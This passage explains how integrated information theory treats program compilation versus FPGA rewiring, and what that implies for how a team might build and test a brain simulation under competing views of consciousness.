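According to integrated information theory, none of the three changes alters the causal structure of the chip. Compiling a program puts different patterns into memory, so at most it changes which states the circuits pass through. A field-programmable gate array is different because loading a file changes its wiring. If a design tool removes or rearranges connections to save space on such a chip, it changes which parts affect one another, and this could change the chip's complexes without changing its outputs.

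How a team should build and test a detailed brain simulation depends on which of these views is right. If matching outputs are enough for consciousness, the team can optimise the program freely and test it by comparing outputs. If the algorithm or the causal organisation matters, an optimisation could remove whatever made the simulation conscious without changing its outputs. The team would have to decide which steps must be preserved, then inspect the running program and intervene in it to check that they were. If integrated information theory is right, the choice of compiler hardly matters on an ordinary computer, and the team should work on the design of the chip.
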